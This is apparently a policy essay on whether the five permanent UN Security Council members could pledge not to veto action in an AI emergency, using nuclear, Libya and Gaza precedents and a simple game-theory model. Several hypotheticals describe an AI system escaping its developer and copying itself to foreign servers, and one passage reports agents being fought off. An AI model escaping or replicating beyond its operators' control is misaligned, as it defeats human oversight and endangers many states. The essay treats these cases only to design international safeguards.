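Neither of the 2015 texts mentions threats to use the veto. Britain's UN ambassador at the time, Matthew Rycroft, hoped for no vetoes "or threats of vetoes" over indiscriminate bombing (Rycroft, in *I’m proud to say that the United Kingdom is signing up*), but his promise in the same speech covered only votes. The gap matters because a permanent member can usually change a draft without voting against it. In July 2022 Russia vetoed an extension of aid deliveries to more than four million people in north-west Syria. Days later it accepted a text that differed only in allowing six months instead of twelve, according to the UK government's *The veto has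 a heavy responsibility*. After a veto like that, sponsors may propose the shorter term from the start to avoid another.

A ban on veto threats would be hard to police, since diplomats make them in private and a remark like "we have serious difficulties with paragraph 4" may be either a threat or an honest comment. But a government that has publicly promised to abstain can't easily threaten a veto if the conditions of its promise are clear. If they are vague, it can still threaten one by saying "we may not find this draft credible".

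### What counts as a credible draft

Britain made the word "credible" a condition of supporting the ACT code, according to a UN official whom Security Council Report interviewed. The organisation suggests that Britain may have feared draft resolutions that served a political agenda rather than the victims. British diplomats were already using the word in July 2015, about a month before the ACT group circulated its final text. They told a meeting on the code that Britain would never veto "credible Security Council action" against mass atrocities, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2015).

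The fear was reasonable, but nobody defined the word. Four votes on Gaza in October 2023, after Hamas's 7 October attack on Israel, show how much the word leaves open to interpretation.

| Date | Sponsor | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Russia | 5, 4, 6 | Too few votes |
| 18 October | Brazil | 12, 1, 2 | Vetoed by the United States |
| 25 October | United States | 10, 3, 2 | Vetoed by China and Russia |
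| 25 October | Russia | 4, 2, 9 | Too few votes |

The first Russian draft, a single page, called for "an immediate, durable and fully respected humanitarian ceasefire". Its co-sponsors included Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *UN Security Council rejects Russian resolution for humanitarian aid to Gaza* (2023). The draft condemned all terrorism and called for the release of hostages, but did not name Hamas. France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Because the draft received only five votes in favour, the UN does not count its defeat as a veto.

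France and the United Kingdom have both signed the ACT code. Japan also counts as a supporter. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect (2022), a research and advocacy organisation, lists it among the participants in a ministerial event on the code in October 2015, but attendance is weak evidence of support, since the United States also took part and has never signed.

The three governments gave different reasons for voting no, according to the United Nations' *With 5 Members in Favour, 4 Against, Security Council Rejects Russian Federation’s Resolution* (2023). Britain would not support a text that failed to condemn Hamas, and did not think Russia had seriously sought consensus. France said the draft lacked several essential elements. Japan objected mainly that Russia had forced a vote while agreement was still possible. In the UN's summary, none of them mentions the code or calls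 the draft "not credible". They may have thought the code did not apply to a general call for a ceasefire.

All three could have abstained without letting the draft pass, because it was four votes short. France and Japan did abstain on Russia's second draft nine days later. So the code seems to have had little influence on anyone's vote. But there was some reason to suspect Russia's motives. After the defeat, its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft had fulfilled its task by starting a substantive discussion. Two days later he told the Council that many members had tried to talk him out of calling the vote, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9442nd meeting*.

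Brazil's draft, put to a vote on Wednesday, was a much more serious effort. Brazil had negotiated it as Council president, it condemned Hamas, and twelve members voted for it. The United States vetoed it, complaining that it did not mention Israel's right to defend itself. Opponents of Monday's weak draft had made the same kind of objection, that something essential was missing.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose an American company's system has escaped and copies are running in the United States, China and Germany. China proposes a resolution ordering the United States to disconnect every data centre the company uses and to give the model's weights to a UN team within 48 hours, but the draft does not mention the copies in China. The United States would have good grounds for refusing. Suppose instead that Kenya and Norway propose that every state where copies are running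 should disconnect them and admit inspectors for 30 days. The United States could say that this draft is not credible either, because it ignores the company's own efforts to regain control, and nobody could prove that it was misusing the word "credible".

A drafter should therefore replace "credible" with tests that outsiders can check. The most useful is a vote count, under which a signatory abstains if nine other members support the draft. This is practical because the Council's president asks for votes in favour first, so a member can see the count before voting against. In October 2023 this rule would have prevented the American veto and the joint Chinese and Russian one, while both Russian drafts would still have failed. The test is not foolproof, since some members vote for a draft only because they expect another member to veto it, and a powerful state can pressure smaller ones for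 their votes.

Two more tests would apply to a draft's content. It should impose the same duties on every state where the system is running, which would exclude the Chinese draft in the example. It should also assign no blame, so that nobody can use it to smear a rival or reject it for failing to condemn one. Governments that want to condemn a terrorist group or a careless company can do so in a separate draft, which the pledge would not cover.

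Members should also have at least 24 hours to read the final text. This minimum would not have met Japan's objection, because Russia circulated its draft on a Friday and the Council voted the following Monday.

### Which measures the promise covers

Before governments promise not to block a resolution, they will want to know how strong its measures could be. The possible measures range from mild to severe, and the Council has used something like each of them before.

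| Measure | What a draft might order in an AI emergency | Nearest precedent | Should the promise cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Preserve logs and share them with inspectors | Resolution 1540 (2004) asked all states to report on their controls over weapons materials | Yes |
| Inspection | Admit experts to a computing site | Resolution 1737 (2006) ordered Iran to give nuclear inspectors the access they needed | Yes |
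| Suspension | Switch off a system or pause a training run | The same resolution ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment | Yes, for the system named in the certificate |
| Sanctions | Stop supplies of chips or computing power | Resolution 1718 (2006) banned sales of arms and luxury goods to North Korea | Only for supplies that keep the system running |
| Force | Disable a site by military means | Resolution 1973 (2011) authorised force in Libya | No |

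The Council can take years to reach the middle of this ladder. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, has argued for stronger procedures since retiring. He points out in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018) that the IAEA first reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the Council took no legally binding action until October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. The Council acted faster on Iran, but by the time it ordered the country to suspend enrichment, Iran had built much of what the order was meant to prevent.

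Promising not to veto the mildest measures could save the most time and require the least sacrifice. Preserving logs places almost no burden on a government. Inspection is more sensitive, although managed access would protect the host's secrets.

Suspension is the measure most likely to stop a runaway system, and the losses it causes vary widely. If a hypothetical company rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about $144 million. The developer can usually restart a training run from a saved copy, so the greater loss may be a month's lead over its competitors. Switching off a system already in use would also disrupt the services that depend on it. The promise should therefore cover only the system the certifiers have named, not all of its developer's systems.

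General economic sanctions are a poor tool for this kind of emergency, because they put pressure on a government over months and do nothing to the software. Cutting off the supplies a system needs is more useful. In an earlier proposal in *Safeguards Noncompliance*, Goldschmidt similarly chose an end to all military cooperation with the defiant state as the final penalty, arguing that this would not harm ordinary citizens.

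A pledge that excludes force would not cover the worst case, in which a host refuses everything while the danger grows. But including force would probably drive away most of the governments the pledge needs. In the nuclear field, Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, proposed that the Council agree in advance to go from a first demand to military action in nine weeks if a state refused to correct a safeguards violation. Christopher Ford had attended the IAEA board's meetings on Iran for the United States. In *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* (2009), he thought this proposal was too ambitious and that only modest steps, closely tied to the inspectors' work, had a chance of acceptance. Under an AI pledge that excluded force, a sponsor could still propose using force, and any permanent member could still veto it.

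### Libya and open-ended mandates

Russia and China have particular reason to distrust a promise to abstain, because they abstained on Libya in 2011 and regretted it. Resolution 1973 authorised states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. It ruled out a foreign occupation but set no end date. Ten members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained with Brazil, Germany and India. NATO then bombed government forces for about seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi.

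Russian and Chinese diplomats have said ever since that NATO turned a mandate to protect civilians into one to change a government. When the two countries vetoed a draft on Syria that October, Russia's ambassador told the Council that it could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience. NATO governments replied that civilians would not have been safe while Gaddafi's forces could still attack them.

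Russia and China could not have stopped the bombing through the Council, because ending the authorisation early would have taken a new resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed. A permanent member can use its veto to keep an open-ended mandate in force as well as to block a new one, so abstaining on such a mandate is much riskier than it looks.

An expiry date removes this risk, since the measures end unless the Council votes to renew them. But a permanent member could then veto the renewal while a dangerous system is still running. Tying the measures to the certificate would solve both problems. The measures would end when the certificate lapsed, and signatories would not vote against renewal as long as the certifiers kept the certificate in force.

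Every draft should also state explicitly that it does not authorise force. The 2006 resolutions on Iran and North Korea implied this by citing Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force. An explicit statement is safer because governments can cite old resolutions to justify force, as the United States and the United Kingdom did in 2003 when they justified the invasion of Iraq partly with a resolution from 1990.

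Neither safeguard can stop a government from acting without the Council, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran in 2025. Russia and China might therefore dismiss a ban on force as worthless, but it would still deny an attacker the legal cover they believe they gave NATO by abstaining.

### Arrangements made before a crisis

The promise so far depends on how governments vote during an emergency. Diplomats working on nuclear weapons have tried to settle more in advance, and someone drafting an AI pledge could borrow their methods.

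#### The reversed vote on Iran

Under resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran but kept a way to restore them, known as snapback. A party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single veto would restore the sanctions instead of blocking them.

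France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. China and Russia rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Council members still disagreed at their next meeting on the subject about whether resolution 2231 remained in force, as *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme sanctions stay in place* reports. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, thirteen of the fifteen Council members objected that it had lost that right by leaving the deal.

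The reversed vote formally restored the sanctions but could not add new ones. China and Russia could still decline to enforce them and, as they did in 2026, veto the panel meant to monitor them. When Western governments moved to report Iran to the Council again in September 2026, The Korea Times' *US, allies push IAEA to report Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described concrete action as unlikely because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

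The main difficulty for AI is that there are no old measures to restore. The Council would have to adopt a set of orders in advance, suspend them immediately and let a certificate revive them unless it voted otherwise. Ford noted that the permanent members would then need agreement among themselves to stop the Council from acting, when normally they need it before the Council can act. Whoever issued the certificate would in effect make the decision. All five members would have to accept this loss of control at least once, by not vetoing the original resolution, and Ford doubted that Russia and China would. A reversed vote seems more realistic after a first emergency, when a third state has agreed to inspections in return for the suspension of measures against it. The resolution should then name exactly who can bring the measures back, since that was the weak point in both disputes over Iran.

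#### A standing resolution

Goldschmidt's main proposal is a standing resolution that would apply to any state the IAEA found in breach of its safeguards agreement. In the 2018 version, the Council would automatically grant inspectors wider access at the IAEA's request and order the state to suspend its sensitive nuclear work. If the state did not comply within 60 days, the Council would meet to impose sanctions, which the permanent members could still veto. He argues that governments would agree to such rules more easily before they knew which state would break them.

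That argument is weaker for AI, because governments can already guess that the first hard case may well involve an American or Chinese developer. An AI version would also need a named certifier, deadlines of days instead of 60 days, and a ready-made list of inspectors' rights. Goldschmidt published a model protocol of this kind in 2009. Writing one for AI would be worthwhile even without a standing resolution, because sponsors could attach it to an emergency draft instead of negotiating access from scratch.

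He also suggested a narrower promise that is closer to a veto restraint pledge than any other nuclear proposal. The five permanent members would declare that, if a state left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, none of them intended to cast the only veto against sanctions on it, though two of them could still veto sanctions together.

This wording would affect the permanent members very unevenly. Since the Cold War the United States has nearly always vetoed alone, while Security Council Report found that China cast all fifteen of its vetoes since 2007 with Russia. China joined Russia on ten of the eighteen Syria drafts that Russia had vetoed since 2011, so a rule against lone vetoes would have covered only the other eight. American negotiators would surely notice this. Requiring nine other votes treats the five more equally, since it does not matter how many of them object.

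#### Nuclear security assurances

The third model is the easiest to sign. In 1968 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that they would seek immediate Council action to help any non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. The Council welcomed their intention in resolution 255. By 1995 China and France had made similar statements, and the Council took note of all five states' statements in resolution 984, which also invited states to offer victims technical, medical and humanitarian help.

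These governments promised to go to the Council, but they did not promise to give up their veto there, even if one of them was the attacker. Ukraine belongs to the treaty as a non-nuclear state. In *Why is the UN secretary-general so worried about Gaza but not Ukraine?*, Goldschmidt (2024) accuses Russia of threatening Ukraine with nuclear weapons since the start of the 2022 invasion. He calls for a new resolution on nuclear threats but concedes that Russia would certainly veto it.

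For AI, each permanent member could issue its own statement, and the Council could take note of them together. The members would not have to negotiate a single text, but five differently worded promises would lead to arguments about what each one meant. The statements would need a sentence about voting, which the nuclear statements lack. They could also offer practical help, such as engineers to remove copies of an AI system or vaccines against an engineered virus. That help might give states without large AI industries a reason to let inspectors in.

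### A sample promise

The illustrative paragraph below could appear in a joint declaration or in five separate statements. It lets the certifiers decide whether measures are excessive, because a signatory that judged this for itself would regain most of the freedom that the word "credible" allowed. It does not settle whether a permanent member may exempt emergencies on its own territory.

> While a certificate for an AI emergency is in force, we will not vote against, or threaten to vote against, a draft resolution that nine other members of the Council support if it meets these conditions. All members have had the final text for at least 24 hours. The draft requires states only to preserve and share information, admit inspectors, disconnect or suspend the AI system named in the certificate, and stop supplying that system with chips, computing power or network access. It places the same duties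 on every state where the system is running. It assigns no blame, states that it does not authorise force, and expires with the certificate. We may vote against a draft if either certifier finds that its measures would probably do more harm than the danger. If we believe that a draft fails any of these conditions, we will say publicly before the vote which one, give our reasons and propose wording that we would not oppose. We may vote as we choose on all other drafts.

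## Why leading AI states may accept restraint for others but not for themselves

The sample promise leaves open whether a permanent member may still veto action on an emergency that it hosts. American and Chinese negotiators would probably want to settle that first. Letting members keep that veto, through a written or unwritten self-exemption, would make the pledge much easier for both countries to sign, but it would also exclude the cases where a pledge is most needed.

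### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its negotiator, Bernard Baruch, told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that his country would give up its bombs if the world accepted a system of control. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for governments that broke the rules. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He added that he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic energy.

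His main argument was that there would be little time for debate. He estimated that a government that seized an atomic plant on its own territory could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Baruch added the clause on the veto himself. The American report he started from had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Time's *International faces to the sun* reports that delegates applauded the speech but complained privately that the clause was "unrealistic".

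The clause would formally have bound the United States like everyone else, but the order of events favoured the Americans. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share everything it knew only after governments had agreed on the controls, put them into operation and set the punishments. The Soviet Union would probably have had to admit inspectors to its mines and laboratories while the American monopoly was still intact.

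Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and enforcement measures afterwards. He also refused any weakening of the veto. The Americans answered in a memorandum that controls would be "wholly ineffective" if a state that had signed the treaty could veto enforcement, according to a press report of the time in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

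The Soviet Union would also have lost more than the United States by giving up the veto. Most UN members then leaned towards the United States, so only Washington could expect to win votes without a veto. Anticipating this, the Soviet government had agreed to the commission in December 1945 only on condition that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters affecting security. In November 1946 Stalin even approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He could therefore accept inspectors in principle and still veto any punishment.

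At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals still banned any veto that would protect a "willful violator", and noted that a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence, according to a report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But they needed the approval of the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

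The veto clause alone does not explain Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this history that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. The ten votes in favour of the plan are weaker evidence for that than they look, because nine of the ten governments had no bombs to surrender.

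An AI pledge would avoid one problem of the Baruch Plan, because no state would have to disarm first and China and the United States could make the pledge on the same day. States that gave up the veto could still be outvoted, however. The Soviet Union faced that risk in 1946, and the United States may face it now. After its heavy defeat in the General Assembly over the UN's AI panel, it can no longer assume that most governments will support it on AI.

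### The exception for vital interests

The veto proposals that followed the Kosovo war included a self-exemption from the start. In the body of its report, published by the Canadian research agency IDRC, the 2001 commission on intervention suggested that a permanent member should not veto a majority resolution in a humanitarian crisis "in matters where its vital national interests were not claimed to be involved". The report's opening summary says "vital state interests" and omits "claimed". Under the wording in the body, a government only has to say that its vital interests are involved to be exempt.

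The commission attributed the idea to an unnamed senior representative of a permanent member. Jeangène Vilmer reports that Hubert Védrine, then French foreign minister, proposed it at the commission's Paris meeting in May 2001. So the exception probably came from a government that would have benefited from it.

France kept the exception when it revived the plan in 2012. France's case, as set out in Gulf News, was that "no agreement could be attained" without it because some permanent members were attached to the balance of 1945. To make the exception awkward to use, France proposed that a member invoking its vital interests would have to explain itself in public and propose a credible alternative. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, by contrast treated national interests as a reason to suspend the veto in their February 2015 position.

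The public French-Mexican declaration does not mention vital interests. President François Hollande did not mention them either when he promised in September 2015 that France would never use its veto where there had been mass atrocities. Jeangène Vilmer writes that French officials found this promise too constraining and afterwards spoke only of "credible" drafts. That word gives a government some of the freedom that an exception for vital interests would, and it sounds better than citing national interest.

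The United States chose a vaguer exception. In September 2022, about six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, US ambassador to the UN Linda Thomas-Greenfield announced six principles for Council members. Under the third, the United States would refrain from using the veto "except in rare, extraordinary situations" (Thomas-Greenfield, 2022, *Remarks By Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield On The Future Of The United Nations*). She said a permanent member that used the veto to defend its own aggression "loses moral authority", and counted 26 Russian vetoes since 2009 against four American ones. President Biden repeated the promise to the General Assembly that month and expressly included the United States, according to VOA's *President Biden Urges UN Reform*.

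Between October 2023 and November 2024, the Biden administration vetoed four draft resolutions on the war in Gaza, as many vetoes as Thomas-Greenfield had counted for the whole period since 2009. The Trump administration vetoed two more in 2025, although the other fourteen members supported both. It is hard to say that any of these vetoes broke the promise, because a government that decides for itself what is extraordinary can always decide that the current case qualifies. A war involving a close ally is easy to describe that way.

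### When a universal pledge is worth signing

The incentive to claim an exemption can be written as a short formula. Suppose that one AI emergency is coming and a government must decide now whether to sign a universal pledge, which covers its own emergencies as well as everyone else's. Let *q* be the chance that the emergency is its own. Let *b* be what the government gains when the Council acts on another state's emergency, and *c* what it loses when the Council acts on its own, both compared with having no pledge. The expected value of signing is

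(1 − *q*)*b* − *qc*

which is positive only if *q* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*).

If the gain and the loss are equal, the government should sign as long as the emergency is more likely to be in another country than its own. If the loss *c* is ten times the gain *b*, it should sign only if the chance that the emergency is its own is below 1/11, or about 9%. The ratio of ten is invented, but a large ratio is plausible because the benefit of stopping a foreign danger is spread over many countries and may never be visible, while a shutdown order at home immediately hits one country's companies and armed forces.

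Nobody knows *q*, but a country's share of the world's AI computing power gives a rough estimate of it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China at about 15%. Both shares are above 9%. If *q* is 75%, the United States should sign only if its loss would be less than a third of its gain. If *q* is 15%, China could accept a loss of up to about 5.7 times its gain.

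These figures are uncertain. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and omits secret military sites. Computing power is also a poor guide to where misuse might occur, since a small group could make a virus with a modest model almost anywhere, which should lower the American figure. An emergency can also have more than one host. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain might count as a host even if the system were running in an American data centre. Still, *q* for the United States would have to fall a very long way to drop below 9%.

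A self-exemption removes the term *qc*, so the value of signing becomes (1 − *q*)*b*, which can't be negative. On this arithmetic, a government will always prefer a pledge that exempts it. Its rival will reason in the same way. The table treats the two computing shares as probabilities, leaves 10% for the rest of the world, and sets *c* at ten times *b* for both governments. It shows expected gains or losses in units of *b*.

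| Arrangement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | 0 |
| Universal pledge | −7.25 | −0.65 |
| Only the United States exempt | +0.25 | −1.40 |
| Only China exempt | −7.40 | +0.85 |
| Both exempt | +0.10 | +0.10 |

If only the United States were exempt, China would be worse off than with no pledge. It would risk a resolution against itself and get no help with danger from the United States, the most likely source. So China would insist on the same exemption or refuse to join, and the United States would do the same if the positions were reversed.

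With these numbers, both governments prefer mutual exemption to a universal pledge, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if neither took the selfish option. A government prefers the universal pledge only if its rival's chance of hosting the emergency, multiplied by *b*, is greater than its own chance multiplied by *c*. If each side's loss is bigger than its gain, this cannot be true of both, because each would have to be less likely than the other to host the emergency. Better communication or more trust would therefore not be enough without a change in *b* or *c*.

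Even if permanent members exempted themselves, the pledge would limit their ability to protect their friends, as they have over Syria and Israel. Let *s* be the share of foreign emergencies that involve an ally or an important customer, *d* a member's loss when the Council acts on one of those, and *b* its gain when the Council acts on any other. Restraint towards third states benefits the member only if *s* is below *b*/(*b* + *d*), which is 25% if *d* is three times *b*. The US share could easily exceed that, since many of the foreign sites able to run the most advanced systems use American chips and belong to American companies or their partners.

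The arithmetic mainly helps show which facts would have to be different for a leading AI state to accept a universal pledge. Governments do not decide by formula, and *b* and *c* would vary greatly from one emergency to the next.

### Where the five permanent members stand

None of the five permanent members appears to have taken a public position on an AI veto pledge, so their views have to be inferred from what they say about the veto and about AI. The last column of the table is a judgement.

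| Permanent member | Position on veto restraint | Position on AI at the UN | Likely response to an AI pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Joined both atrocity pledges | Convened the September 2026 meeting | Would probably support it, perhaps with an exception for vital interests |
| United Kingdom | Joined both atrocity pledges | Has a well-funded AI security institute | Sympathetic, but would watch Washington |
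| United States | Joined neither; reserved the veto for "rare" cases in 2022 | Rejects global control of AI | Would refuse a universal pledge |
| China | Joined neither; wants decisions case by case | Calls for closer cooperation | Would support cooperation but avoid a promise about its vote |
| Russia | Joined neither; rejects any limit | Not a leading AI developer | Would refuse |

The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 is the best recent evidence on AI. France convened it during the General Assembly's opening week, and Stanciuc reports it was the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio. The company leaders asked for more international involvement than some governments wanted to offer. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make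 the most important decisions, according to The Indian Express.

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted it to share good practice instead of "establishing a global regulatory scheme". The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Trump repeated the point at a summit in Shenzhen in November, although he also said of superintelligence that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The administration prefers the name SI, for superintelligence, to AI.) A promise about emergency votes is not a regulatory scheme, but the administration objects even to an advisory panel and is unlikely to give that difference much weight.

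China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that governments should work more closely together and that emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI needed to improve. He said nothing about giving up a vote, though his remarks seem compatible with a pledge. The formula suggests that a universal pledge would suit China better than it would suit the United States. With the computing shares above, China would prefer a universal pledge to mutual exemption if its loss were less than five times its gain, while the United States would prefer it only if its loss were less than a fifth of its gain. As long as China expects the United States to refuse such a pledge, it can support cooperation without having to limit its own veto.

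Russia has gone furthest in ruling out a pledge. Kirill Logvinov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for international organisations, told the news agency TASS that Moscow would never give a "green light" to proposals to limit the veto, whatever the reason, as Komsomolskaya Pravda reported in November 2026. He called the veto a burden of special responsibility, not a privilege.

The formula does not predict Russia's refusal. Russia has a small share of AI computing, so the next AI emergency is unlikely to be Russian, and Russia should welcome a way to act on an American one. But the formula leaves out the precedent a pledge would set. Jeangène Vilmer points out that Russia is not a major economic power and rarely finds enough votes on the Council to pass or defeat a draft without its veto, so the veto is one of its few remaining sources of influence. A concession on AI might lead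 to others on Ukraine or Syria. That risk does not depend on Russia's share of AI computing, and for Russia it probably outweighs anything a pledge about AI could bring.

Britain's support for veto restraint is less secure than its signing of both the ACT code and the French-Mexican declaration suggests. In 2015 it signed the code but not the declaration, partly to avoid irritating the United States, according to Jeangène Vilmer. Britain has since joined the declaration although the United States has not, so it may now be more independent. AI would test that independence more than atrocities do, because British security institutes and companies depend heavily on American developers.

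#### The US-China channel

The two leading AI states, the United States and China, prefer to deal with each other directly. Two days after the Council's meeting, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also includes a line for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

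By November the dialogue between the US and China had begun. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Later that month he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

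A government can only give a useful warning if it knows what has happened. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither American nor Chinese companies currently provide the information that a warning channel between the two countries would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more authority over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several agencies. A warning from either government might therefore be late or wrong even if the sender was honest.

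The channel is encouraging in one respect for anyone drafting a veto pledge, because both governments have accepted that an AI incident at home can legitimately concern the other and that they should share information about it. But each still decides what to report, and no third country sees the messages. The channel offers some of the benefit of cooperation while leaving each government in full control of its own emergencies, roughly as a self-exemption would. Washington and Beijing may also come to see it as a reason not to involve the Council.

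### The case for a self-exemption, and replies

The most serious worry is that rivals would abuse a universal pledge. The United States and Britain raised a similar concern about veto restraint over atrocities, fearing that Russia or China would pass what diplomats call a spoiler resolution, which claims to address the crimes but undermines other action. The temptation would be greater with AI, because suspending a competitor's best system would directly benefit the sponsor commercially and militarily. A rival might even steal a model, release it to cause an incident, and then demand that the Council shut down the original.

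Independent certifiers and the conditions in the sample promise would make this much harder. But a rival that had hidden its part in the incident might still fool the certifiers. A government that expected even one hostile resolution during a crisis could reasonably want to keep a way to block it.

The secrecy objection is easier to answer for a commercial data centre, where inspectors can usually do their work without copying a model's weights. But if the runaway system belongs to an intelligence agency, inspectors who read its logs may learn what the agency was doing and to whom. Baruch faced a similar difficulty and proposed to release atomic information in steps, as each part of the control system took effect. Technology may eventually help too. Bengio told the Council in September 2025 that researchers were working on hardware and software to verify AI agreements between countries that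 do not trust each other, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Until such tools exist, a leading military power is unlikely to let foreigners into its classified systems on the basis of a political declaration.

Leading AI states may also resist restraint on themselves because they fear losing their lead. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That record is discouraging for proposals to stop AI development. A veto pledge would require less, because it would pause one system for a limited time after something had gone wrong, and a system that its operator cannot control has little military value. However, the host would be certain to lose its lead, even if the danger turned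 out to be a false alarm, and a government that believes its rival is a month behind will see a 30-day suspension as a substantial concession.

France also defended the exception for vital interests on practical grounds, saying that nobody would sign without it. This is probably true of a universal AI pledge that covers strong measures, but it does not follow that the exemption has to be total. A government that insists on a veto over the shutdown of its own AI systems may not need one over a request to preserve their logs.

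### What could change the calculation

The cost *c* would fall if a host needed other governments' help. Suppose a system escapes from an American company and copies itself to servers in China, Brazil and twenty other countries. American engineers can switch off the machines at home, but only foreign governments can order the others disconnected. A binding resolution would do something that Washington badly wants and cannot do itself. In such an emergency *c* could even be negative, and the host would gain from the pledge whatever the value of *q*. There was a small hint of this need for foreign help at the September meeting, when Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that his company had used a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents, because comparable American tools had tighter restrictions.

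Washington has presented the Council's role as global control, which makes *c* look as large as possible. Supporters of a pledge might do better to start with the case of an American AI system on foreign servers.

A disaster could raise *b*, since a government whose citizens had died in a foreign accident would value the power to prevent another. But fear does not reliably produce agreement. Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, and each side concluded that the danger was a reason to secure its own position first.

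The chance *q* might fall as more countries build advanced systems, though probably too slowly to matter for a pledge in the next few years. A new president could change the American position much sooner. The 2022 statement on the veto was vague, and the United States did not keep to its spirit, but it shows that an administration can volunteer to limit its own veto without waiting for Russia or China.

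Negotiators can also propose that a veto require the support of several permanent members. In 2008 the US Genocide Prevention Task Force, a bipartisan group, suggested that permanent members give up the veto in atrocity cases unless three of them agreed to use it. Applied to AI, this rule would stop a host state from vetoing a resolution alone. But China and Russia would still need a third member, while the United States could seek support from Britain and France, so Beijing would see the rule as designed to disadvantage it.

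A split by type of measure seems more promising. If hosts gave up their veto only over information and inspection, which are among the milder measures, both *b* and *c* would shrink, but *c* would probably shrink more. If *c* were a tenth of *b*, the limit on *q* would rise to about 91%, and even a country with 75% of the risk should sign. That ratio, like the earlier one, is invented, and *c* might well be higher for inspection. The illustrative clause below could follow the sample promise.

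> When we are the host of an AI emergency, we will not vote against a draft that meets the conditions above and only requires states to preserve and share information or admit inspectors. We may vote against a draft that orders stronger measures on our territory, but before the vote we will explain publicly why we oppose it and propose another way to end the danger. We will not use this exception to protect any other state. This paragraph takes effect once both China and the United States have accepted it.

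The clause's second sentence borrows the French conditions on vital interests, and its last sentence deals with the problem of who goes first. The clause has a serious gap, because it would not allow the Council to shut down a runaway system if the host state had a veto and objected. It would at least get inspectors to the site, and a host that still refused to act would be doing so after they had reported their findings. If Washington or Beijing will not accept inspectors, the drafter could reduce the first sentence to preserving and sharing information, which is close to what the two governments have already said they will do for each other.

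## What a partial pledge would achieve

A partial pledge is one that some permanent members do not join, or that excludes emergencies on their own territory. This is probably the only kind achievable for now, because Russia refuses any limit on the veto and the leading AI states have strong reasons to exempt themselves.

### The veto record before and after 2015

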